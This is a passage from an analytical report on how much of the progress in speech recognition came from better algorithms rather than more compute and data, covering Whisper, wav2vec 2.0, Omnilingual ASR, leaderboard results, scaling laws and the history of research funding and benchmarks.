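| 769 million | 12.3% | 26.4% | 19.1% | 9.3% |
| 1,550 million | 12.2% | 25.6% | 20.8% | 8.7% |

Increasing the model's size from 39 to 244 million weights reduced English errors by 42%. The next sixfold increase reduced them by only 13%, but still reduced errors in the other languages by 37%.

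More data showed the same pattern. These results are for the 769-million-weight model, trained on random portions of the full collection:

| Hours of audio | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

The first doubling of the training data removed 36% of the English errors, and the last increase, more than twelvefold, removed 9%. Deep Speech 2 had cut its errors by about 40% with a tenfold increase in data, but it started with much less. Radford and colleagues suggest that the gains may have slowed because the model was too small, or trained too briefly, to make use of so much audio. They also suggest that English recognition may have been close to the limit of what people can transcribe. The second explanation fits the easy tests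 better than the hard ones, where error rates were still above 25%.

The effect of training Whisper on many languages and translation at once depended on scale. At low training compute, a model trained this way did worse on English than an English-only model with the same compute for English, but in the largest experiments it did better.

### What each route economises on

Wav2vec 2.0 uses computing power to reduce the need for transcribed audio, but it must be fine-tuned for every new use. Whisper reduces the need for both careful transcription and fine-tuning by using computing power and an enormous collection of captioned audio. By the same counting method as before, training the first large version of Whisper took about 2 × 10^21 operations. The improved version that produced the test results above trained two and a half times as long and used about ten times the compute of wav2vec 2.0.

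Wav2vec 2.0 made a larger algorithmic advance than Whisper. It borrowed the Transformer, CTC and masking, but learning the sound units and the training task together was new, and the paper measured the effect of doing so. Whisper used a five-year-old network design, and Google researchers had already trained on 162,000 hours of imperfectly transcribed audio in 2018. OpenAI used four times as many hours and added transcript filters and a text format that let one network transcribe, translate and identify languages.

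Neither the wav2vec 2.0 team nor the Whisper team trained an older method on the same recordings with the same compute, so we can't calculate a compute-equivalent gain for either model. An older supervised method couldn't have used audio without transcripts at all. If the extra audio counts as scaling up, wav2vec 2.0 still deserves credit for making it usable, and Whisper's filters deserve less credit for doing the same.

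### Omnilingual ASR

In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) kept wav2vec's 2020 training task but increased the network to 6.5 billion weights and the audio to 4.3 million hours. They then fine-tuned the network on about 120,000 hours of transcribed speech in more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no recogniser had covered before. Pretraining the largest network took about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, more than 200 times as many as the 2020 network.

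Meta reports character error rates, which count wrong letters instead of wrong words and are usually lower. The two tests below are FLEURS, which consists of short read sentences in 81 languages, and audiobooks in eight well-supported languages. The first two Omnilingual models use CTC, and the last two have a Transformer decoder, which adds 1.2 billion weights.

| Model | Encoder weights | FLEURS | Audiobooks |
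|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | – | 22.6% | 2.0% |
| Omnilingual, CTC | 0.3 billion | 11.8% | 4.1% |
| Omnilingual, CTC | 6.5 billion | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Omnilingual, with decoder | 0.3 billion | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| Omnilingual, with decoder | 6.5 billion | 5.6% | 2.4% |

The smallest Omnilingual model has about half of Whisper's average error on FLEURS, but it beats Whisper in only 37 of the 81 languages. The largest model beats Whisper in 65. Whisper's average is high because it does extremely badly in some languages for which it had little training data, so the difference in averages is weak evidence of a large algorithmic gain.

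The decoder gives better evidence of an algorithmic gain, because the pretraining was the same. On FLEURS, the 0.3-billion-weight encoder with a decoder matched a 3-billion-weight CTC model at an error of 7.8%, using about a twelfth of the compute, counting pretraining and fine-tuning. On the audiobooks, a 1-billion-weight encoder with a decoder matched the same CTC model at 2.7%, using about a fifth of the compute. Part of this gain came from Meta telling the decoder, but not the CTC models, which language and script to expect. CTC models for rare languages often failed by writing in the wrong script.

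Greater scale also replaced engineering for individual languages. In 2023 Meta built a recogniser with 1 billion weights, using 500,000 hours of unlabelled audio, and trained extra layers separately for each language. Its error on a 102-language version of FLEURS was 6.3%. Omnilingual ASR reached 6.2% without the separate layers, or 6.1% with an added language model. That is a small reduction in error for more than six times the weights and eight times the audio, although the new model also covers hundreds more languages.

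### The strongest recognisers of 2026

Developers usually report results on tests they choose themselves. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) instead score recognisers with the same program and time the open ones on the same type of graphics processor. By 27 March 2026 they had compared 86 models. They measure speed by dividing the length of the audio by the time taken to transcribe it, so a score of 100 means that the recogniser transcribes 100 minutes of speech in one minute.

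| Model | Weights | Error, short English recordings | Speed | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 2 billion | 5.42% | 525 | 14 |
| IBM Granite Speech 4.0 | 1 billion | 5.52% | 280 | 6 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen | 2.5 billion | 5.63% | 418 | 1 |
| IBM Granite Speech 3.3 | 8 billion | 5.76% | 145 | 5 |
| Qwen3 ASR | 1.7 billion | 5.76% | 148 | 52 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet v2 | 0.6 billion | 6.05% | 3,390 | 1 |
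| Mistral Voxtral Small | 24 billion | 6.62% | 54 | 8 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.5 billion | 7.44% | 146 | 99 |
| Omnilingual ASR, with decoder | 7.7 billion | 8.14% | 66 | 1,676 |

Six of the ten most accurate systems attach a speech encoder to a large language model, a network already trained on a great deal of text. This is a new form of the old division between acoustic model and language model, but developers can now train the two parts together. Most of the six use a Conformer encoder, a 2020 design that adds convolutional layers to a Transformer. A large language model isn't essential, though, since Cohere's recogniser ranked first with an ordinary Transformer decoder.

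Models whose encoders were pretrained with self-supervision have done poorly on this test. The best of them, Omnilingual ASR, ranked 53rd. It did much better on German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, with an average error of 4.39% against 4.81% for Whisper. Transcribed English speech is plentiful, so developers have little reason to train English models on less of it.

The ranking is different for long recordings. ElevenLabs' commercial system had the lowest error rate, at 7.32%, and Cohere's was the best open model, at 9.73%. Canary Qwen and Whisper tied at 11.2%, although Canary Qwen was well ahead of Whisper on short clips.

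Cohere released Transcribe 2 in December. *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports an average error of 4.39%, the lowest of any open model and third overall behind two commercial services. The previous model's error is now listed as 6.26%, up from 5.42% in March. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) describes the addition of private recordings in five accents in the meantime, and the harder mix of tests probably explains the increase. Comparing the two models' current figures is therefore fairer, and it shows a relative reduction in error of 30% in nine months with the same number of weights.

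A different index, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, shows an even larger jump. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun reduced its error there from 4.7% to 1.7% between one model and the next. The 1.7% can't be compared with Cohere's 4.39% because the two were measured on different recordings.

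### Small models that match larger ones

Several recent models match or beat older ones that are two to eight times their size:

| Newer model | Older model | Test | Error, newer and older | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet v2, 0.6 billion | Whisper large-v3, 1.5 billion | Short English recordings | 6.05% and 7.44% | 23 times |
| Parakeet v3, 0.6 billion | Whisper large-v3, 1.5 billion | Five other languages | 4.81% and 4.81% | 15 times |
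| Granite 4.0, 1 billion | Granite 3.3, 8 billion | Short English recordings | 5.52% and 5.76% | 1.9 times |

Cohere's newest models also fit the pattern. Faisal reports that a version of Transcribe 2 with a quarter of the weights outperforms the full-sized model from March. In November, Reson8 released a model with 0.5 billion weights that covers more than 40 languages. 't Hart (2026), in *Rumble-2-Flash*, reports that it transcribes audio at over 7,000 times the speed of speech, with accuracy comparable to that of models 3 to 60 times its size.

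Both models ran on the same type of processor, so Parakeet's speed advantage over Whisper means it needs much less computation to recognize speech. Much of the saving comes from the decoder. Whisper's decoder runs a large network for every piece of text, while Parakeet's is small and predicts how much sound each piece covers, so it can skip ahead in the audio. Some of the saving comes from Parakeet v2 handling only English. Extending it to 25 languages raised its English error rate from 6.05% to 6.32%.

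The gain in training compute is unknown. A small model can match a larger one because its design is better or because its developers trained it for longer or on better transcripts, and the leaderboard doesn't list training time or transcript quality.

Models with equal word error rates can also differ in how accurately they transcribe the most important words. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, tested 300 workplace recordings full of email addresses, file paths and phone numbers. Whisper large-v3 and the smaller Parakeet v3 both had a word error rate of about 10%, but Whisper got 87.3% of these exact values right and Parakeet 78.8%, so Parakeet made about two thirds more errors on them.

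Better methods have also helped live transcription, where the recogniser can't wait for the end of the sentence. EconoTimes' *Researchers Report 5.76% Error Score for Confucius4-R2T2* (2026) describes a model, built on Qwen3 ASR, that receives speech in 160-millisecond pieces. Its error averaged 5.76% on 13 English and Chinese collections, compared with 21.01% for Qwen3 ASR under the same conditions. Qwen3 ASR does well on complete recordings, so the new method mostly fixed its weakness in live transcription.

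### Where error rates are still high

Recognizing speech is still difficult when several people talk at once, especially far from the microphone. On one set of meetings, Whisper's error rate was 16.9% when each speaker wore a headset and 36.4% with a single distant microphone. Newer models have probably improved on these 2022 figures.

Larger models alone did not solve the problem of accents. In recordings from the European Parliament, Whisper's error rate on accented English was 18.8% for the model with 39 million weights and 20.8% for the one with 1,550 million. On the other English speeches, the larger model reduced it from 11.6% to 7.2%. In interviews with African American speakers, the improved large model got 16.2% of words wrong, compared with 4.0% in TED talks, though the talks are also more carefully spoken.

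Young children's speech is even harder to recognise. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* reports that an open model trained on children's speech got 31% of words wrong at ages 3 to 4, about 10% between 5 and 11, and 5% from age 12. Even so, it made roughly half as many errors as the leading open alternatives.

Error rates are highest in languages with little transcribed speech. Omnilingual ASR gets 3.1% of characters wrong on average in the 249 languages with more than 50 hours of transcripts, and 18.0% in the 546 with fewer than 10 hours. Transcripts with 18% of characters wrong would need heavy correction. Errors at that rate would spoil more than 60% of five-letter words if they fell at random, though the actual share is lower because errors cluster.

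More than 5,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have no transcripts in the training data. For these, Keren and colleagues trained a version that takes a few transcribed recordings as examples before it transcribes a new one. They tested it on 32 languages excluded from training. With ten examples, it got 14.4% of characters wrong, compared with 26.3% for a CTC model without examples. Choosing examples similar in meaning to the new recording reduced the error by up to another 11%.

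## Estimating the algorithmic share from the cases

Algorithmic gains in speech recognition are measured in different units. Harpy's search needed fewer machine instructions, Microsoft's first deep networks needed fewer hours of transcribed speech, and later networks made fewer errors. Estimating the algorithmic share of progress requires converting all of these gains into equivalent amounts of computing power. The conversion requires a test that stayed the same, an old and a new method trained on the same recordings, and a scaling law, which is a formula for how error falls as compute or data grows.

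### Separating data from methods

More data and better methods often arrive together, and the credit each one gets depends on which comes first in the calculation. Microsoft's 2012 results on telephone calls from NIST's 2003 test include all four combinations:

| | 309 hours of speech | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GMM | 27.4% | 23.0% |
| Deep network | 19.8% | 15.6% |

Adding the extra speech first lowers the error from 27.4% to 23.0%, which is 31% of the total fall on a logarithmic scale. Adding it after the network lowers the error from 19.8% to 15.6%, or 42% of the total. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is the average over the two orders, which attributes 37% of the fall to the data and 63% to the network.

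The network's 63% reflects computing power as well as algorithms, because the network needed more computation for each hour of speech. Separating the two requires a scaling law.

### Scaling laws for speech

Most scaling laws add a floor to the power law fitted to Berkeley's networks:

error = floor + k × C^(−a)

C is the amount of compute or data, or the number of weights. The floor is the irreducible error, which would remain however large C became, and the exponent a determines how fast the rest of the error falls as C grows.

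Three sets of experiments give scaling exponents for speech. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained two kinds of end-to-end recogniser at Baidu. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained networks at Amazon to predict sound. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *OWLS*, trained multilingual recognisers of a single design in seven sizes.

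| Experiment | What falls | Largest scale | Exponent | Increase that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Character error rate | 11,940 hours | 0.299 | 10 times the speech |
| Droppo and Elibol, LSTM | Prediction error above the floor | 23,000 hours | 0.167 | 64 times the compute |
| Droppo and Elibol, Transformer | Prediction error above the floor | 23,000 hours | 0.197 | 34 times the compute |
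| Chen and colleagues (OWLS) | Word error rate, English | 9 billion weights | 0.18 | 45 times the weights |

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu looked for the best network size for each amount of speech. This matters because small networks soon stop improving. One with 1.7 million weights levelled off at about 170 hours of speech, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. The two kinds of recogniser had almost identical exponents, and the researchers concluded that a better design lowers the whole curve without making it steeper. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, a 2019 follow-up, estimated that speech recognition would need 33 times more data to reach its target accuracy, while predicting text one character at a time would need 971 times more.

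The Baidu exponent is for data, so it has to be converted to one for compute. If the size of the best network grows as the square root of the hours of speech, compute grows as the hours to the power 1.5, and the exponent for compute is 0.20. If the size grows in proportion to the hours, the exponent is 0.15. Hestness and colleagues expected the growth to lie between these two cases, but tested too few network sizes to measure it for speech.

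Amazon's networks predicted the next few slices of sound in recorded voice commands. Their exponents therefore describe errors in predicting sound, not word errors, and Droppo and Elibol left the connection between the two to later work. They also fitted curves to fully trained networks and got exponents below 0.02. The constants in those fits imply that the curves describe total error, most of which was irreducible. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that fitting a curve without a separate term for irreducible error can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size.

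The OWLS exponent comes from the average error on six English collections, which fell from 12.1% with 0.25 billion weights to 6.3% with 9 billion. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so compute grew roughly in proportion to the weights. Most of the improvement came among the smaller models. Between 2 billion and 9 billion weights, the error fell by only 11%, which implies an exponent of 0.08. Adding more training speech also soon stopped helping a model with 1 billion weights, unless the speech came from a new kind of source.

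Apart from that last figure, these exponents are two to four times the 0.0575 fitted to Berkeley's networks of the 1990s.

### A worked estimate for Switchboard

On the Switchboard half of NIST's 2000 test, a GMM system of the kind laboratories built in the 2000s, which adapted to speakers and made several passes, had an error rate of 17.1%. A single LSTM neural network from Microsoft's human-parity recogniser, as revised in February 2017, had an error rate of 8.9% on the same test. Both were trained on about 2,000 hours of speech.

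| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 17.1% and 8.9% | Published |
| Quality of the two language models | Equal | Assumed |
| One GMM training pass | 80 processor-days | Published for an IBM system of 2004 |
| Useful speed of that processor | 1 billion operations per second | Assumed; could be 0.3 to 3 billion |
| One LSTM training pass | 2 days on a graphics processor | Published |
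| Useful speed of the graphics processor | 3 trillion operations per second | Assumed, from Baidu's published speed in 2015 |
| Number of training passes | Equal | Assumed |
| GMM exponent | 0.045 to 0.094 | Calculated from published results at 309 and 2,000 hours |
| GMM compute | Proportional to hours of speech | Assumed |

One pass took about 7 × 10^15 operations for the GMM and 5 × 10^17 for the LSTM, so compute grew about 75-fold.

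The right exponent here is the GMM's, not one from the neural scaling laws. To match the LSTM, a GMM would need its compute to grow by a factor of:

(17.1 / 8.9)^(1/a)

This factor is about 1,100 with the steeper GMM curve, from the 2003 test, and about 2 million with the shallower one, from the 2000 test. Dividing by 75 to remove the effect of the LSTM's extra compute leaves an algorithmic gain of 14 to 27,000 times, and an algorithmic share of 38% to 70%. Uncertainty about the 2004 processor widens the range for the share to about 20% to 80%.

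An error floor would raise the estimated algorithmic share. If 4% of words, roughly the human error rate Lippmann reported for Switchboard, were impossible to recognise, the GMM's curve would be steeper, but its errors above that floor would also have to fall by a larger factor. The second effect is stronger, so the lowest central estimate rises from 38% to 51%. If a GMM levelled off before reaching 8.9%, as Wegmann and Gillick's view of the HMM's limits suggests, the share would be meaningless.

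The calculation becomes useless for larger improvements. Microsoft's complete recogniser of August 2017 had an error rate of 5.1%. On the same two curves, a GMM would need between 400,000 and 500 billion times as much compute to match it.

### The same change at an easier error rate

The gain almost disappears if the target is the GMM's own error rate of 17.1%. The calculation then uses the network's exponent to estimate how much less compute the LSTM could have used. Exponents from 0.15 to 0.20 give factors of 26 to 78. For comparison, the OWLS models' error fell by 48%, the same relative reduction as from 17.1% to 8.9%, when compute grew 36-fold.

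The LSTM could therefore have reached a 17.1% error rate with between 1/78 and 1/26 of the compute it used, while the GMM used about 1/75 of the LSTM's compute. The gain is between 0.3 and 1, meaning the LSTM needed at least as much compute as the GMM. The algorithmic share at this error rate is zero or negative.

Microsoft's 2011 deep network offers a rough check. It reached 16.1% on the same test, slightly better than the GMM, and Microsoft's later timings imply that it used about 2 × 10^17 operations. If training took ten passes, the GMM used about 7 × 10^16 operations, a third as many, so the network didn't save compute.

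*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes the same problem for image classification. Better algorithms seem to matter little when the target is easy, because the old method soon reaches it with more compute, but they appear to explain nearly everything when the target is so hard that the old method might need almost unlimited compute. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the choice of target could change an estimated rate of progress about tenfold.

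### When a high share means little

Carnegie Mellon's researchers ran their recognisers on much the same computers throughout the 1970s programme. If computing power doesn't grow, its growth factor is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the formula gives an algorithmic share of 100% for any gain. Harpy's search was about 11 times as efficient as an exhaustive one, but a search only 1% more efficient would also have given 100%.

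The table applies the formula to some of the other gains in the history of speech recognition.

| Change | Type of compute | Algorithmic gain | Growth in compute | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy's search, 1974–76 | Recognition | 11 | None | 100% |
| Two-pass search at Bolt Beranek and Newman, early 1990s | Recognition | 20 | 4 to 8 | 59–68% |
| Faster search for dictation, 1977–97 | Recognition | 20 to 200 | At least 10,000 | At most 25–37% |
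| GMM to LSTM, at 8.9% error | Training | 14 to 27,000 | 75 | 38–70% |

Harpy has the highest algorithmic share but the smallest gain. The share for the early 1990s is higher than the share for dictation partly because it covers only three years of hardware progress, and a single good idea can easily contribute more than three years of faster chips. The dictation figure uses the largest measured gains in search over about 20 years.

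The measure of growth also matters. The first three rows are based on computer speed, while the last is based on the compute researchers used for training. Training compute can grow much faster than computer speed when laboratories buy more machines or train for longer.

### Estimates for other fields

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) surveys earlier estimates for linear programming, logic solvers, computer vision and other fields, but lists none for speech recognition. The closest comparisons are therefore with other kinds of computing.

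| Field | Algorithmic gain | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|
| Grace's six domains | 50–100% as large as hardware gains | 33–50% |
| Linear programming, about 2001–2020 | 9 times, against 20 for hardware | 42% |
| Mixed-integer programming, about 2001–2020 | 50 times, against 20 for hardware | 57% |
| Image classification, 2012–2019 | 44 times | 28% or 61% |
| Image classification, after 2012 | Compute needed halves every 9 months | 25–70% |
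| Language models, after 2012 | Compute needed halves every 8 months | 5–40% |

The two programming rows come from an experiment by Koch and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues summarise. Linear programming finds the best plan under given constraints, and the mixed-integer version requires some quantities to be whole numbers. Koch and colleagues ran old and new programs on old and new computers, so they could measure both kinds of progress directly.

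Hernandez and Brown reported the 44-fold gain in image classification in their 2020 study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained 15 published designs and compared the compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The algorithmic share is 61% if computing power doubled every two years, as in the usual version of Moore's law, and 28% if it doubled every six months, the rate Ho and colleagues cite for actual training runs.

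The last two rows are Shapley values. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to 124 image classifiers, with separate terms for compute, data and the year of publication. They attribute 65% of the improvement between AlexNet and the 2015 network ResNet-50 to algorithms. Between AlexNet and the much larger BiT-L, they attribute 41% to algorithms, 47% to compute and 12% to data.

Ho and colleagues applied a similar method to 231 language models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, the algorithmic gain would be about 22,000-fold, while compute grew about a millionfold. The algorithmic share would then be 42% on a logarithmic scale, slightly above their Shapley range. Their method can't separate better algorithms from better training data.

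The range for Switchboard, 20 to 80%, covers almost all these estimates, so it can't show whether algorithms mattered more in speech recognition than elsewhere. An experiment like Koch and colleagues' would help far more than a better formula. Researchers would train a GMM recogniser from the 2000s with the compute of a 2017 network, and a modern network with the compute of the older recogniser.

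### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in language models. They changed one part of a small Transformer at a time, such as how it represents the position of a word, and measured the compute needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes reduced the compute by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including published estimates for inventions they didn't test raised the total to about 76, which is still almost 300 times smaller than 22,000.

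In their comparison of LSTMs and Transformers, they subtracted the floor and found exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Let C be the compute used by the Transformer and C′ the compute an LSTM would need for the same result. Then:

C′ = constant × C^(0.093/0.067) ≈ constant × C^1.39

gain = C′ / C ≈ constant × C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4, without any new invention.

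The revised version of the paper puts the total gain over an LSTM at 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels. Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale. The move to an early form of the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between network size and the amount of text contributes a factor of 3.7. At 10^16 operations, a very small training run, the total gain is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

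The choice of baseline can also make algorithms appear to improve steadily when they haven't changed. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models that share one improved Transformer design but use more compute each year. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

These figures depend on extending the curves far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had only 29 million weights. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way moves the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 36,000. The paper's first version, from November 2025, put the gain at over 20,000.

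Two replies to that first version accept its main argument. One is Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* by Anson Ho, who led the study behind the 22,000-fold estimate. He agrees that scale-dependent gains probably explain part of the measured progress, but objects to extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. He also thinks better training data explains much of the progress, because models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

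Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated how much algorithmic gains depend on compute. They counted mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, as a fixed twofold gain, but later experiments suggest that this gain also grows with compute, reaching about sevenfold at 10^22 operations in one estimate. Forethought also compares progress from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in compute. The gain is 21,400-fold with the actual growth, according to the first version of the paper, and 155-fold with compute fixed at 10^18 operations. On a logarithmic scale, about half the progress would have happened without the growth in compute, nearly all of it from the switch to Transformers.

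The evidence from speech points the same way, though the effect may be smaller. Droppo and Elibol's exponents imply that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 1.5, although the LSTM was better in their smallest models. In Microsoft's 2012 results, the deep network's advantage over the GMM also grew with the amount of data. Going from 309 to 2,000 hours of speech lowered the network's error by 21% and the GMM's by 16%.

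Hestness and colleagues found that two designs had the same exponent, which seems to contradict this, but their experiment is weak evidence about larger changes, such as replacing GMMs with neural networks or LSTMs with Transformers. Both their recognisers processed the sound with LSTM layers and differed mainly in how they turned the result into letters.

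## Did scarce computing power help or hold back better algorithms?

When computing power stands still, algorithms account for a high share of progress even if the inventions are small, so that share can't show whether scarcity made researchers more inventive. The circumstances of each invention are better evidence, because a shortage of computing power may have led researchers to a method or kept them from finding it until they had more.

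### The case that scarcity drives invention

Efficient algorithms are most valuable to people who can't afford more computers. Harpy's beam search, IBM's fast match and Dragon's rapid match all came from researchers whose recognisers would otherwise have been too slow to use. Semafor's article on AI companies short of chips made a similar argument, as did an early 2026 article on the economics site Econlib about the AI industry as a whole. The Econlib article argues that energy costs and limited data will stop companies from scaling up forever, so major improvements in AI will require efficiency and "algorithmic cleverness". This is a forecast of what the industry will need, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find better algorithms.

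The best-known recent example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. DeepSeek trained its V3 language model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Its engineers wrote software that moved data between chips while they calculated, so the chips spent little time waiting. DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at about $5.6 million, far less than most observers expected. After the company released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, many commentators concluded that the export controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

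The slow connections probably did influence the software, since engineers with faster connections would have had less reason to write it. But the $5.6 million leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic and supports the controls, replied that training costs were falling quickly across the industry and that V3 fit the trend. If so, scarcity affected which savings DeepSeek found more than how fast it found them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

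### The case that invention needs computing power

Research also needs computing power, because researchers must run each new method and compare it with the old one. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 and estimates the computing power used to develop each. Among those that took significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. Yet about half of the 36 would have been possible with no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. The catalogue may understate the need for computing power, because it includes only methods that later proved useful in very large models.

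A speech project of the early 2000s shows how scarce computing power both helped and held back better algorithms. *Pushing the Envelope—Aside* (Morgan, Zhu and colleagues, 2005) describes neural networks that examined up to half a second of sound and passed their results to an ordinary GMM recogniser as extra inputs. The networks worked best when their size grew in proportion to the amount of training speech. Doubling both quadruples the computation, so an 87-fold increase in speech, from 23 to 2,000 hours, requires about 7,600 times as much computation.

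The researchers called this a great burden on experiments. To reduce it, they trained separate networks for men and women, used only part of the speech in the early passes, and adjusted the training schedule to need fewer passes. They also tried new ideas on small tasks, such as recognising spoken numbers, and tested only the best on telephone speech. Scarce computing power made their training more efficient, but it also limited what they could test, and trials on small tasks could miss methods whose advantage appears only at larger scale.

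Scarce computing power is one possible reason for the slow progress between the early 1970s and about 2010. Researchers have also blamed interrupted funding, the design of the benchmarks and a lack of transcribed speech.

### Pierce's letter and interrupted funding

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Labs, published a letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, summarises the letter's scientific argument that people hear very little of what others say and fill in much of the rest from memory. For example, native speakers on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a general speech recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

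Pierce's attack on the researchers was harsher. Liberman's obituary *Fred Jelinek* (2010) quotes his complaint that most of them behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". Pierce said they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and he called the work "an experience, not an experiment" because nobody gained any clear knowledge from it.

Furui writes that the letter stopped speech recognition research at Bell Labs. It resumed a few years later under Itakura, a researcher sent by the Japanese telephone company NTT. By 1988 the laboratory had built recognisers for up to several hundred words, according to *Speech Recognition Research at AT&T Bell Laboratories* (1988). Liberman thinks the letter did much wider damage. In his account, most other American companies and academics spent the following decade on small vocabularies or avoided the field,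 while Jelinek's group at IBM worked on general dictation.

Interrupted funding may explain the slow decades at Bell Labs, where progress stopped and resumed with the money, but it doesn't explain them for the field as a whole. ARPA's programme began only two years after the letter, with $15 million according to IEEE's *Speech Recognition*, a history in slides, and IBM's group started in early 1972. The ARPA programme ended in 1976, and Liberman dates DARPA's next one to 1986. In between, IBM achieved real-time dictation and the Bakers founded Dragon.

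A lack of funding also can't explain why deep networks came so late. DARPA's EARS programme paid for a "Novel Approaches" project from 2002 that included work on neural networks by Morgan and colleagues.

Pierce's scientific argument was partly right. The dictation programs of 1997 worked without a native speaker's intelligence, and their knowledge of language came mostly from counting words. But better language models later produced about 40% of the fall in error in one of Microsoft's 2016 networks, so predicting words from context mattered a great deal.

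### Benchmarks that rewarded small refinements

Pierce's criticism also influenced how DARPA ran its later research. Liberman writes that DARPA first adopted shared tests mainly to persuade sceptics that its new programme would avoid "glamour and deceit". Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten, but Liberman credits the tests with stable funding and with letting a great many small improvements accumulate.

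Hervé Bourlard, who had helped develop the hybrid recognisers, thought the pursuit of lower error rates suppressed innovation. In *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* (Bourlard, 1995), he argued that researchers had tuned the leading methods for years, so almost any sufficiently new method would make recognition worse at first. He mentioned one line of work that had raised the error rate to 130% before it succeeded. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) developed the argument in a journal article with the same title.

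Hermansky and Morgan (2003), in *Show What You Know*, restate it as a formula:

error = F(P)

Researchers can tune a speech recogniser by accepting every change that reduces its error rate and rejecting the rest. If the error rate has only one low point across all possible settings, this rule can reach it. If there are several, researchers can get stuck at one that isn't the lowest. Suppose the standard design has an error rate of 20%, and a new design has 25% now but would have 15% after five years of tuning. A laboratory that judges designs by this year's test will drop the new one.

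*Speech Communication* printed several replies, including short comments by Flanagan (1996) and by Mariani, Gauvain and Lamel (1996). Jelinek called his *Five speculations (and a divertimento)*. He was known for saying that airplanes don't flap their wings, meaning that machines needn't copy people. In his reply, quoted in lecture slides from the International Speech Communication Association (ISCA, 2014), he added that airplanes "have wings nevertheless" and that recognisers should of course use knowledge of hearing and speech production. This was a real concession, because much of the 1996 article promoted its authors' own methods, several of them based on human hearing. But one can accept his point and still think that researchers should judge those methods by their error rates.

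The hybrids of the 1990s support Bourlard's argument. They lost to the best Gaussian systems in 1998 largely because the methods for adapting to speakers had been developed for Gaussian mixtures. *Should recognizers have ears?* (Hermansky, 1998) describes the same difficulty with methods based on human hearing. Researchers often tested these methods inside a system finely tuned to other methods, and at least one thing usually went wrong.

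Adding a less accurate component can also improve a recogniser. In *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, Morgan, Ellis and colleagues used a new summary of the sound to transcribe broadcast news. Berkeley's largest network with this kind of input made more errors than Cambridge's recurrent networks, but the combined system made fewer errors than either alone.

The Toronto group's first deep networks and Microsoft's Switchboard network already beat the older systems they were compared with, so deep networks didn't have to go through a period of worse results before they improved. Switchboard was a shared test, so other laboratories could compare Microsoft's result directly with their own. Such benchmarks probably slowed work on neural networks in the 1990s, but they later helped to spread the improved networks.

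The early tests also gave researchers little reason to save computing power. According to the IEEE slides, the Resource Management evaluations of 1987 to 1990 did not measure speed. A laboratory could therefore lower its error rate by using a slower recogniser, but it got no credit for a faster one with the same accuracy.

### Too little transcribed speech

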